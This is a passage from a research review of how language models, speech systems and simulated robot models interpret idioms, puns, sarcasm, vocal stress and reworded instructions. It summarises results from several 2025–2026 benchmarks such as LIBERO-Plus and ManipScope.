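Some recent tests can't reveal this leaning because the figurative answer is always right. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models and translation systems on Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco. In one task, the model chooses between a literal and a figurative English translation of an expression such as "there is dough in his belly", which describes someone evasive. A model that always picked the less literal option would score 100% without knowing any Darija.

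In the same study, R'baiti and colleagues also asked models to write the translation themselves, which is harder to do by elimination. They found that models performed differently on the two tasks, and concluded that recognising the intended meaning is a separate ability from producing it. A robot needs something closer to the ability to produce it.

A model may also find a figurative meaning where none exists. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) made up 200 Persian idioms and proverbs, some by changing one word of a real idiom to a word with a related meaning or a similar sound. They then asked six models whether the expressions were real, using both "Is this fake?" and "Is this real?" so that a model couldn't do well by always answering yes. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at rejecting the inventions, but most of the models had trouble telling the more convincing ones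 from real idioms.

A speech recogniser that mishears an idiom also produces a phrase with one similar-sounding word in the wrong place. A model that accepts near-misses could help a robot recover, for example by treating "knock it of" as "knock it off". It could also lead the robot to mistake an unusual but literal order for a garbled idiom. Hosseini and colleagues tested only written phrases, so their results don't show which would happen more often.

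### How the two readings compete inside a model

The leaning towards figurative meanings may be related to the order in which a model processes a phrase. Oh and colleagues, whose unfinished sentences about kicking the bucket appeared earlier, traced this process using 245 English idioms that people had rated as plausible in their literal sense. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and repeated the main experiments on three others.

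A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, one part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part transforms the result. The researchers listed 20 possible next words that fit the figurative reading of each idiom and 20 that fit the literal one. They then added up the probabilities that the model gave to each list:

F = total probability of the 20 figurative words

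L = total probability of the 20 literal words

They tested what a component does by altering its output and measuring how F and L changed. If disabling a component lowers F and raises L, the component was helping the figurative reading.

The first few layers retrieve the figurative reading. Disabling attention at the idiom's words had the largest effect in the second layer, where F fell by 0.30 and L rose by 0.16. Disabling the same components had much less effect on plain sentences such as "He would kick the container because he was so", which suggests that they do something specific to idioms. From about the fifth layer on, disabling components at the idiom's words made almost no difference.

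The next step happens at the word after the idiom, which in these sentences is "because". In the middle layers, the model's internal state at that word becomes more similar to the figurative meaning than to the literal one. When the researchers replaced this state with the one from a sentence that used the word "die", F rose by up to 0.17. When they used the state from the sentence about kicking a container, L rose by up to 0.13 and F fell by up to 0.10. So the state at this word carries a summary that favours the figurative reading, and it influences what the model writes next.

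The model can also use the words "kick the bucket" directly when it picks the next word, bypassing the summary, and the literal reading mostly takes this route. Oh and colleagues isolated the direct route by changing the idiom's words while holding the state at "because" fixed. Removing the literal reading from this route lowered L by up to 0.25, whereas removing the figurative reading lowered F by only 0.10. The two readings therefore reach the final step together and compete there.

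When an earlier sentence called for the literal meaning, the model's first layers still retrieved the figurative one, but more weakly. Attention in the following layers then used that context to strengthen the literal reading. When the researchers disabled attention in those layers, the figurative reading became stronger again. A literal reading therefore seems to depend on a correction that comes after the model has already retrieved the figurative meaning.

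This would explain the MIDI results if the correction is often too weak, but the experiment doesn't test that. In the part about context, Oh and colleagues kept only the cases in which the context had already moved the model in the right direction, so their results show how a model succeeds with a literal use but not what goes wrong when it fails. The models they tested were also far smaller than GPT-5.2 or Gemini.

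In spoken commands, unlike these sentences, "knock it off" often comes last, so there is no "because" to hold the summary. Another token, perhaps a full stop, would have to hold it. People may also give the helpful context afterwards, as in "pull the plug, the bath's full". Models of this type process text from left to right, so their state at "plug" can't reflect the mention of the bath, and they would have to correct their interpretation when they process the later words.

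Researchers have had little success adjusting this process from outside. Almheiri and colleagues shifted the internal states of two small models towards patterns associated with either recalling facts or reasoning. Even when they chose the best layer for each language and task, average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

### Idioms in speech

All the tests so far use text. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested how well systems translate spoken German and Russian into English. For each language, it used 250 sentences containing idioms and 250 from news articles, all read by a synthetic voice. One German example is "Es ist mir wurst", which literally means "It is sausage to me" but is used to mean "I couldn't care less".

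Some systems translated directly from the sound, while others were cascades. The researchers scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality where higher is better. The table gives the German scores and how far scores fell from news to idioms in both languages. Seamless is a family of models that can translate speech directly, transcribe it, or translate text.

| System | News, German | Idioms, German | Loss, German | Loss, Russian |
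|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless, direct from speech | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Seamless transcript + Seamless translator | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Seamless, correct text | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Whisper, direct from speech | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Whisper transcript + Seamless translator | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Whisper transcript + DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

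Mishearing wasn't the main problem. The German idioms were harder to translate than the German news, but Whisper transcribed them more accurately, with a word error rate of 2.4% compared with 4.0% for the news.

The two direct systems had the lowest idiom scores in both languages. Zaitova and colleagues suggest that systems that work on text are better at processing meaning, and that direct systems may have trouble combining sound with meaning. They looked for signs of this by making each system translate from the unfinished output of its earlier layers. Given a Russian sentence about still waters, Whisper produced nothing useful for roughly the first 20 of its 32 layers. It then produced unrelated text, including "The T-shirt of the Russian national team", and a partly correct translation just before the end. The last layer turned that into the literal "In a quiet room you know who is leading".

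The results may mean that a direct system uses most of its layers to turn sound into words and has few left for working out what they mean. The method can't prove this, because the part of the system that writes the translation never learned to work from unfinished output. Blank text may mean only that this part couldn't use the output it received.

The table also gives a simpler explanation for most of the difference. The big improvement came with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model trained on far more text. When Seamless translated its own transcript instead of the sound, the loss on idioms shrank by only 0.02 in German and 0.01 in Russian. Whisper's direct translations lost no more on idioms than the cascade in which Seamless translated Whisper's transcript. A cascade helps here mainly because it can use a model like DeepSeek-V3. A fair test of the two designs would compare the same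 large language model working from sound and from a transcript.

These systems tended to err towards literal translations, while the language models in MIDI more often erred towards figurative readings. The difference arises partly because Zaitova and colleagues picked only idioms that need a figurative translation, so a system that took everything figuratively would not have been penalised. A robot could make either mistake, depending on which model interprets the command.

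Transcription can also fix a phrase's meaning too early. Pickard and colleagues point out that Brazilian Portuguese normally hyphenates *ovelha-negra* when it means the black sheep of the family, but not when it means an actual black sheep (*ovelha negra*). The two sound the same, so a speech recogniser has to pick a spelling. If it adds the hyphen, a farm robot's language model will receive a strong hint that the phrase is an idiom, even if the speaker means a real sheep.

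### From choosing a meaning to acting on it

In all these studies, models choose, rank, translate or continue a text, but none of them acts on an idiom. Researchers have come closer to testing that by giving simulated robots reworded instructions such as "fire up the stove".

A robot would also need to estimate how likely its interpretation is to be right, as in the earlier example of the bath. The tests count a model as right whether it gives the correct answer a probability of 51% or 99%, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they would cause an accident such as a flooded bathroom. The tests also don't let a model ask what the speaker meant. A model that can't decide still has to pick an answer, so a non-understanding looks the same as a misunderstanding.

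The context in these tests also differs from a robot's. MIDI describes the situation in words, and AdMIRe uses pictures as the answers. A robot that hears "pull the plug" may get no description and have to notice for itself that the bath is nearly full. To test that, researchers would have to run a bath, give the order both literally and as an idiom, and record whether the robot drained the water, stopped what it was doing or asked what was meant.

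## Tests of humour, sarcasm and tone of voice

Suppose a robot trips while carrying a pan of soup, and its owner says "oh great, do that again". The owner might say the same words sincerely after the robot throws a ball for a delighted dog. To tell the complaint from the order, the robot has to link "that" to what it has just done and judge whether the owner would want it repeated. If not, it should not repeat the action, and should perhaps clean up the spill.

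The words help a little in recognising sarcasm, since "oh great" often introduces a complaint. The voice can help too, but its cues vary. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that slow speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages, while pitch rises in some studies of English and falls in others. The situation is often the best guide, but most tests give models only the words, or the words and the voice. They leave out the event, such as someone spilling soup, that would show that "oh great" is sarcastic.

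### Puns that no longer work

Puns are among the easiest jokes to test, because each relies on a word with two meanings or on two words that sound alike. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), ChatGPT could explain puns that followed a familiar pattern but failed on other kinds. *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) reported that language models recognised and explained puns satisfactorily.

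As with idioms, a high score may come from memory rather than from working out the two meanings. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tried to separate these by spoiling 200 puns. One of their examples is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". They replaced "dragon" in four ways:

- "wyvern", which is a similar creature
- "prolong", which means much the same as "drag on"
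- "brag gone", which sounds similar but makes no sense
- "tick", a random word

If a model relies on memory instead of checking for both meanings, it will match most of a familiar joke and label it a pun even though one meaning has gone. GPT-4o did best of the seven models, yet it correctly rejected only 33% of the puns with a similar-sounding replacement and 59% of those with a replacement like "prolong". All the models were right about 80% of the time or more on ordinary sentences without puns, so they weren't labelling everything a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models restore the original word while working out their answer. A robot running such a model might treat an order as a joke because it resembles one.

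Stock formulas misled the models as well. In the standard collection of puns, 171 of the 173 test sentences built on formulas such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" were puns, so a model could score well by recognising the formula. Zangari and Marcuzzo made a new set with equal numbers of puns and non-puns for each formula. One pair begins "I used to be a comedian, but my life became" and ends with either "a joke" or "chaotic". Of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as puns, 98% were puns on the standard test, compared with 80% on the new set.

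People may disagree about whether a failed pun still counts as one, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that some of their replacements could have created new puns by accident. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent work hasn't tested the strongest models either. In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to help sort their puns by type, but the large models they tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a model small enough that a robot might run it on board. When they asked it for the hidden word in a pun, many of its wrong answers sounded little like the word in the sentence.

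### Spoken puns

Someone who hands a robot a salad bowl and says "lettuce begin" wants the robot to start. A speech recogniser must transcribe the pun as either "lettuce" or "let us", so the transcript loses one of the two meanings.

In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that work directly from sound and four cascades on 4,434 clips. Most clips were synthetic readings of written puns and ordinary sentences, but some were recordings of real people, including contestants at a pun competition. The table compares GPT-4o-Audio with a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o on the real recordings.

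| Task | GPT-4o-Audio, from sound | Whisper + GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the clip contains a pun | 85% | 85% |
| Name the exact word that makes the pun | 50% | 56% |
| Find the hidden word when it sounds similar | 61% | 72% |
| Find the hidden word when it sounds identical | 77% | 85% |
| Give both meanings of a single word | 51% | 67% |

Using a transcript did not hurt this cascade's performance and may have improved it. Su and colleagues think that a strong recogniser makes fewer transcription errors. A language model has probably also learned from text that "lettuce" sounds like "let us", so it can recover the joke from either spelling.

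The answer key may have favoured the cascade. Su and colleagues made the key for the real recordings by transcribing them with Whisper, having another language model find the puns, and checking the results by hand. But the cascade also located and explained puns better in the synthetic clips, where the pun words came from an older written collection. The advantage is less clear with other models. On the real recordings, Gemini 2.0 Flash found similar-sounding hidden words more often from the audio (63%) than from Whisper's transcript (52%).

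### Sarcasm with and without sound

Many tests of spoken sarcasm build on MUStARD, which Castro and colleagues released in 2019. It contains sarcastic and sincere snippets of dialogue from TV shows, with video, sound and transcripts, as the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) explains. Researchers usually score such tests with F1, which falls when a system misses sarcasm or raises a false alarm:

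F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The review *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025) reports that earlier systems trained to detect sarcasm scored about 74% to 75% on MUStARD and its larger successor, MUStARD++.

Comparing a model's scores on the transcript with and without the sound gives an idea of what a cascade loses. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) made this comparison with 214 statements from German TV shows known for their sarcasm. Averaged over the sarcastic and sincere statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 81.7% from the transcript, 67.0% from the sound and 86.9% from both. A cascade with a perfect recogniser would therefore have lost about five points, although in a test this small that is only ten or so statements. People given only one of the transcript, sound or silent video did best with the sound, whereas the models did best with the transcript.

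Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MUStARD++ and on Chinese stand-up comedy, with two models that accept both text and sound. Adding the sound raised F1 by 1.0 to 6.8 points. With sound, the newer model, Qwen3-Omni, missed 7.5 fewer sarcastic remarks per 100 English clips but wrongly flagged 9.8 more sincere ones. Its F1 rose by 2.7 points even though it made more mistakes in total, because F1 doesn't count sincere remarks that are correctly recognised. In Chinese, it had 9.7 fewer misses and 8.6 more false alarms. Chen and colleagues conclude that sound doesn't help models detect real sarcasm, but the fall in misses is hard to reconcile with that.

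The false alarms tended to come from clips with high pitch and irregular pauses. These features are a poor guide to sarcasm, since the sarcastic speakers in the English clips had lower voices than the sincere ones. To test whether the features caused the errors, Chen and colleagues raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses in sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. The two models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, depending on the model and on whether the researchers had filtered out the words. Gemini 3 Flash mislabelled fewer of the altered clips, 5% to 17% across both languages.

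Frightened people may also speak in a high voice with uneven pauses. A robot with this bias could mistake a panicked "stop, go back" for sarcasm and carry on. This risk is worth checking for, but Chen and colleagues tested comedy rather than emergencies, so their percentages don't measure how likely it is.

### From comedy to commands

Comedians and actors deliver sarcasm to an audience that expects it, and the sarcasm of someone mopping up soup may be much less obvious. Chen and colleagues say they know of no collection of natural conversation with both sound and sarcasm labels. PodSarc, a 2025 collection, uses a podcast instead of television, but podcasters also speak for an audience. None of these collections includes people giving orders to a robot.

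About half the clips in Chen and colleagues' test are sarcastic, a far higher share than a robot is likely to hear. Suppose ten of every 1,000 commands a robot receives are sarcastic. If the changes in Qwen3-Omni's English results carried over, adding sound would make the robot catch one or two more of the ten sarcastic commands but wrongly flag about 190 more of the 990 sincere ones. Ordinary commands are less theatrical than sitcom dialogue, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice. But a robot that ignored every command it took for sarcasm could still do more harm than one that treated every command as sincere.

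In the German test, the models did worse when Scott and colleagues gave them up to 15 seconds of what came before each statement. Talk from earlier in a TV show is a weak substitute for a robot's knowledge of its own actions, though. A robot that has just detected a falling pan has direct evidence about what "do that again" refers to, and these tests don't show whether a model would use that evidence.

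### Stress that changes the instruction

Stressing a different word can change what a speaker wants, but a plain transcript doesn't show which word was stressed. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026) gives the example "You can't sit here", where the stress decides whether the speaker objects to the place or to sitting. Similarly, "don't put the *red* cup on the shelf" suggests that another cup could go there, while "don't put the red cup on the *shelf*" suggests that the red cup should go somewhere else.

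For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record sentences with the stress on different words, then asked models to choose between two possible meanings. A model with only a plain transcript could not tell the versions apart and should get about half right.

| System | What it receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sound | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | Correct transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
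| WhiStress + GPT-4o | Sound, which WhiStress turns into a transcript with stress marks | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sound | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | Sound | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | Sound | 64.6% |

The cascade with WhiStress beat the leading general-purpose models that heard the recording directly. A cascade can therefore preserve the meaning carried by stress if its recogniser marks the stress in the transcript. The models' errors seem to come mainly from failing to detect stress, since GPT-4o did well once it had the marks. Training can also improve a direct model. One that Yosha and colleagues trained on about 17,000 synthetic recordings scored 86.2%, the same as GPT-4o with correct marks.

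One professional actor, who knew which meaning to convey, made all the recordings in the main test. On a second set with four speakers, the WhiStress cascade again scored higher than Gemini, with 79.7% against 72.7%. Someone talking to a robot while carrying shopping may stress words less clearly than these speakers did.

Sometimes the words suggest where the stress will fall. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested how well models could sort words from English speech into three classes of emphasis. The best text model got 68.8% right and the best speech model 84.7%. The text models mostly made the same mistakes, which fits the researchers' view that text determines only part of the emphasis and a listener has to hear the rest.

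### Questions and reluctant agreement

Intonation can also distinguish an order from a question. "Turn off the heating" is an order when the voice falls, but it may be a request to confirm what someone else said when the voice rises. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes three ways in which a model can misinterpret such a sentence. It may fail to pick up the intonation, pick it up but represent the wrong category, or represent the right category but not use it in its answer. A wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A better microphone or sound encoder might help with the first problem but would not help with the last.

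Models also seem to rely on the words to identify emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on speech whose tone either matched or contradicted its words. When the words were neutral, the models tended to label the emotion neutral, whatever the voice expressed. When the words and voice conflicted, the models failed to tell the emotions apart.

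Tone of voice matters when a robot asks for permission. If a person answers "Shall I lift you now?" with a frightened "yes", the robot should check again before lifting. Ayllon and colleagues, whose tests of recognisers appeared earlier, also tested voice agents on recordings in which the user said "yes" while sounding hesitant, afraid, angry, confused or reluctant. People rated the agents' responses on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest average score, 3.76, followed by GPT-Realtime-2 at 3.74.

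Ayllon and colleagues tested whether 15 systems were using the voice by comparing their performance with the sound and with just a transcript. In ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with the sound and five did worse. In nine more natural scenarios, four did better with the sound, ten did worse and one stayed the same. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from the sound in both sets, but nine systems gained in one set and lost in the other.

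Some of these reversals could be due to chance, because there were so few scenarios and only one response to each. Even so, they give a robot builder little reason to assume that a system that accepts sound will notice a frightened "yes". Sound helped most often in the scripted scenarios, which are the less natural of the two sets.

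## Tests of simulated robots given reworded or spoken instructions

In the tests of idiom and tone so far, a model only had to choose or explain a meaning. In a simulator, the model also moves a virtual robot, so researchers can see what a reworded instruction makes it do. They can return every object to exactly the same place and try another wording as often as they like, without damaging real objects.

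### The LIBERO tasks

Many of these tests use LIBERO, in which a simulated arm works at a table with objects such as bowls, groceries and a stove. The robot's model receives camera images and a typed instruction such as "put the moka pot on the stove". Software tracks the objects and records a success if they reach the right state before time runs out.

LIBERO has 130 tasks. The standard test uses 40 of them, in four groups of ten called spatial, object, goal and long. In the object group, the robot puts a particular grocery item in a basket. In the long group, it must complete two tasks in a row. Good models now succeed in more than 95% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test reuses the training tasks and their exact instructions, with the objects in barely different positions. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements it has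 memorised.

To check whether a model understands its instructions, researchers keep the scene and the goal fixed and change only the wording. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, had a language model rewrite the instructions in three ways. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", the results included:

- Extra context: "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove".
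- Descriptions instead of names, with the plate becoming "the flat surface used for holding food".
- A stated outcome instead of an action: "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove".

The goal isn't always as fixed as researchers intend. A person given the first version might expect to turn on the burner afterwards, but the simulator checks only the plate.

### When one word decides the outcome

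In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for small changes in wording that have large effects. They tested a version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence, that was trained on the 40 standard tasks. The model attempted each phrasing once in each of 50 fixed arrangements of the objects.

On one stove task, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when the instruction was "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time when it was "turn on the stove". By the Wilson calculation used earlier, the true rate is at least 93% for the first wording and at most 16% for the second, so luck can't explain the gap. "Switch on the stove" also worked every time, but "switch on the hot plate" worked 2% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the model's success rate by 56 percentage points.

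A colloquial phrase can therefore work better than a plain one, but this doesn't show that π0.5 understands the idiom. The unfamiliar phrase may have left the model to do whatever it usually does in that scene, which may be to turn on the stove. Running the model with a blank instruction would help to separate the two explanations. Watts and Cui don't claim to know what causes these differences. Zhou and colleagues saw a model carry out "turn on the stove" reliably, so the plain phrase doesn't always fail.

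Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases and counted a difference if it was at least 18 points and had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they note that about 21 pairs could pass by chance. On tasks π0.5 had trained on, 44% of the pairs passed, far too many to be chance, which is strong evidence that single words matter. On other tasks only 5% passed, about what chance alone could produce, so the evidence there is weak.

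The published examples are the most dramatic, so they show how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs. Of the 23 sets of phrases that passed, Watts and Cui removed eight because the losing phrase could have referred to more than one object, but they kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase won.

They found similar effects in π0, an older model, using a different simulator called SIMPLER. When the instruction no longer mentioned that an eggplant was purple, success fell from 69% to 8%. On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points, so a rule such as "always mention the colour" wouldn't help. Vague words such as "thing", "drink" and "can" generally led to less success than specific everyday names, so informal speech may cause more failures.

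Changing just one capital letter, from "Pepsi" to "pepsi", raised success by 44 points. In a cascade, the speech recogniser, not the speaker, determines whether the word is capitalised. The word error rate (WER) usually ignores capitals, so it doesn't capture this difference.

### Convoluted and everyday wording

Watts and Cui also tested whole sentences that a language model had made convoluted. On ten tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, its success rate fell from 97% with the original instructions to 47% with the convoluted ones. On 18 tasks outside its training, the rate was 52% with the original instructions, 50% with everyday rewordings and 48% with convoluted ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where it has been trained to.

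People don't usually speak in deliberately convoluted sentences, so for the SIMPLER tasks Watts and Cui showed acquaintances videos of the robot succeeding and asked how they would request the same thing from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The 37 responses came from people aged 11 to 85 and contained 363 different phrases. The participants didn't see the original instructions, and the researchers left typing errors in.

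π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with these phrases, 24.5% with the convoluted instructions, and 36.1% with the original ones. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from one phrase for each of 12 tasks. The similar results for the first two suggest that natural speech could be as hard for this robot to understand as sentences meant to confuse it. This version of π0 had already trained on reworded instructions, which is the standard remedy.

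### Rewriting the instruction first

Watts and Cui propose changing the instruction instead of the robot. They first measured how well the robot did with thousands of phrases. Claude, a language model, then condensed the results into 10 to 20 written rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A language model uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot moves.

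Most of the evidence for π0's rules came from an indirect measure. Only eight of the 228 tasks that supplied evidence could run in the simulator. For the others, the researchers compared the gripper movement that π0 predicted with the movement in a recorded demonstration. This measure correlated only moderately with actual success (0.54).

The table shows π0's performance on 12 tasks that were not used to make the rules, with Claude rewriting the instructions. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the relative gains that Watts and Cui report.

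| Source of the instructions | Unchanged | Rewritten without the rules | Rewritten with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, convoluted | 24.5% | 24% | 31% |
| People | 23.0% | 25% | 28% |
| Language model, everyday style | 26.0% | 30% | 31% |

The rules helped most with convoluted instructions. With everyday instructions written by a language model, rewriting alone gave most of the gain, and the further gain from the rules could be due to chance. The robot still failed about 70% of the time, so wording was only one cause of its failures.

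Searching for the best wording gives an idea of how large that part is. With the original instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that involved objects its training instructions never mentioned. With the best phrase the researchers could find for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent trouble with new objects may therefore come from their unfamiliar names. But finding those phrases took repeated attempts at each task, which a robot working in a kitchen doesn't get.

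On LIBERO, rules made in the same way raised π0.5's success with everyday rewordings from 93.6% to 97.8% on trained tasks, removing about two-thirds of the failures. Success on other tasks didn't change. The largest gain came from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" and "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 percentage points on the roughly nine phrases, out of 200, that used those words.

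A rule like this works only when the words could mean just one thing. In a kitchen with both a stove and a portable hot plate, changing "turn off the hot plate" to "turn off the stove" would cause a misunderstanding that the original words avoided. Rewriting can also make a working instruction fail. When language models rewrote the original SIMPLER instructions without the rules, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, though this test also used only 12 phrases.

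The rewriting also takes time. A model first describes the request in light of the camera image, which takes about 2.5 seconds. Applying the rules then takes Claude another 10 seconds and Gemini 17. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model running locally, takes one or two seconds and brought similar gains, so a robot may not need a large model for this. Even with Qwen, the two steps take about four seconds, which is too long for "stop", so that command would have to bypass the rewriting.

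### Robots that ignore the instruction

Other researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that instructions have little effect on robots' models. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an order to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still put the dressing in the basket. When they kept the order but removed the dressing from the scene, the robot reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and grasped the air.

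Fei and colleagues tested a model, OpenVLA-OFT, without any instruction. Its success in LIBERO's object group barely changed, and they report a significant drop only in the long group. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to continue with the original task.

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers describe their results. Fei and colleagues call the ten models they tested "largely insensitive" to language, but their rewritten instructions lowered success by 14 to 50 points, depending on the model, and by 25 on average. They treat this as a small effect because moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position lowered success far more. The introduction to *LIBERO-PRO* describes models as severely sensitive to even minimal paraphrasing, but the paper's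 results describe them as apparently stable when the instruction changes.

A robot can also be sensitive to wording and still not follow the meaning. Suppose its model uses the instruction as a label for selecting a memorised movement. If it recognises the label, it makes that movement. Otherwise, it does whatever it usually did in that scene during training. Let r be the probability that it recognises the wording, and d the probability that its usual action is the one requested. If it carries out every movement perfectly, then

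success = r + (1 − r) × d

When training included only one task in a scene, d is 1, and the robot succeeds whatever wording replaces the usual instruction, even "xxx". When ten equally common tasks share a scene, d is 0.1, and a rewording that lowers r from 1 to 0.5 lowers success from 100% to 55%. Rewording could therefore appear to have no effect on a model in one test but a large effect on the same model in another.

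This account fits π0.5's sensitivity to wording on trained tasks and OpenVLA-OFT's success without instructions in the object group, where the groceries on the table may reveal which task the robot practised. It fits LIBERO's goal group less well. All the tasks there share one scene, so a model without instructions should have done badly there too, but Fei and colleagues single out only the long group. The two models may also differ in how much they rely on language, and nobody has run all of these tests on both.

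Neither kind of model would be safe to instruct. One might ignore "put the knife down" because it has always picked the knife up in that scene, while the other depends on exact wording and might obey that sentence but not "put the blade down".

### Differences between models

LIBERO-Para is a larger set of rewordings that preserve each instruction's meaning. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available robot models on LIBERO-Para, the original instructions and the LIBERO-Plus rewordings. Two of the models, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, also draw on models that learned to predict video. Each figure is the average of three complete runs.

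| Model | Original wording | LIBERO-Plus rewording | LIBERO-Para rewording | Followed the official procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% | Nearly |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 89.0% | 75.7% | Not yet verified |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 83.9% | 74.3% | Yes |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% | 71.3% | Yes |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 89.1% | 70.5% | Not yet verified |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 67.0% | 51.2% | Yes |

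With the original wording, the models score within two points of each other, but on LIBERO-Para they range from 51% to 82%. The top score comes from a run that only approximately followed the official procedure, and the three models with fully comparable runs range from 51% to 74%. A buyer who looked only at the standard scores would not know that FastWAM fails on about half of reworded instructions.

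The models rank differently on the two sets of rewordings. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para, although its lead over the third-placed model on LIBERO-Plus is less than a tenth of a point. All six models scored 9 to 19 points lower on LIBERO-Para than on LIBERO-Plus. A claim that a robot is "robust to rewording" therefore means little unless its maker also specifies the kind of rewording. Neither set consists of things people have said to robots.

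### Choosing the right object

In LIBERO's success rates, picking the wrong object and dropping the right one both count simply as failures. *ManipScope* separates the two, using a two-armed robot in another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. It tested twelve trained models on 48 new scenes built from familiar objects and skills. In 11 of the scenes, the robot had to pick out one object from several. The models failed 9,587 of 13,200 attempts at these. In 84.6% of the failures they moved an object they hadn't been asked to move, and in 12.4% they moved nothing.

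Most of these failures are therefore wrong actions. The robot gave no sign of being unsure, so in an ordinary kitchen someone would have had to notice that it was holding the wrong thing.

The researchers then tested whether the instruction affected the choice. They started a scene from exactly the same position several times and asked for a different object each time. A model passed only if it went for the right object every time. With k objects, a robot that chose at random would pass with probability

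(1/k)ᵏ

The pass rate expected by chance is 25% with two objects and about 4% with three, or 16% averaged over the ten scenes in this part of the study. Ten trained models passed on 39 of 1,000 starting positions, or 3.9%. The researchers left out two other models because one takes task names instead of sentences and the other could hardly do the original training tasks. The ten models did worse than chance because, in 68% of the starting positions, they moved the same object whatever the instruction.

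The models usually favoured the object that the training demonstrations handled first. In one scene, they succeeded 77.0% of the time when the instruction asked for the smaller block, which they tended to pick anyway. In another, they succeeded 1.2% of the time when it asked for the block on the plate, which they tended not to pick. A test with only the first scene would have made them look fairly good at understanding sizes.

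Further checks ruled out two other explanations, poor object handling and the new scenes. Nine of the ten models could reliably do at least nine of the ten related training tasks. When the researchers returned to unchanged training scenes and asked for the blue block, five of the six models tested never moved it first in 100 attempts. The sixth, π0.5, moved it first in 15 of 20 attempts.

The training data may cause this failure. Each scene in RoboTwin's block tasks has a single goal, so a model can learn to complete the task without using the words to choose between objects. But π0.5 and LingBot-VA, which were reportedly trained on the same data, followed instructions about colour in some scenes, so such data doesn't always cause the failure. The tests also can't show whether a model ignored the instruction or failed to recognise which object matched it.

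One model, Motus, generates both the robot's movements and a video of what it predicts will happen. In all 77 cases where the researchers could interpret the video, it showed the robot approaching the object it later touched. In 46 of these, that was the wrong object, so the model had already misinterpreted the request by the time it generated the video. Such a preview could let a person catch the mistake before the arm moves, but a match between the video and the movements is not evidence that the model understood the request.

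### A general model as interpreter

*ManipScope* also tested general AI models working as agents. These agents receive camera images and measurements of the robot's state, then move the robot step by step by calling software tools. An agent running GPT-6 went for the right object under every instruction in 44 of 50 starting positions (88%), so the requests were clear enough to follow, though the trained models mostly didn't follow them.

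The table gives the results for all 48 scenes, with five attempts at each. G0.5 is the trained model that did best on the same attempts.

| System | Success | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 75.7% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 14 minutes |
| G0.5 (trained robot model) | 42.3% | Not given for comparison |
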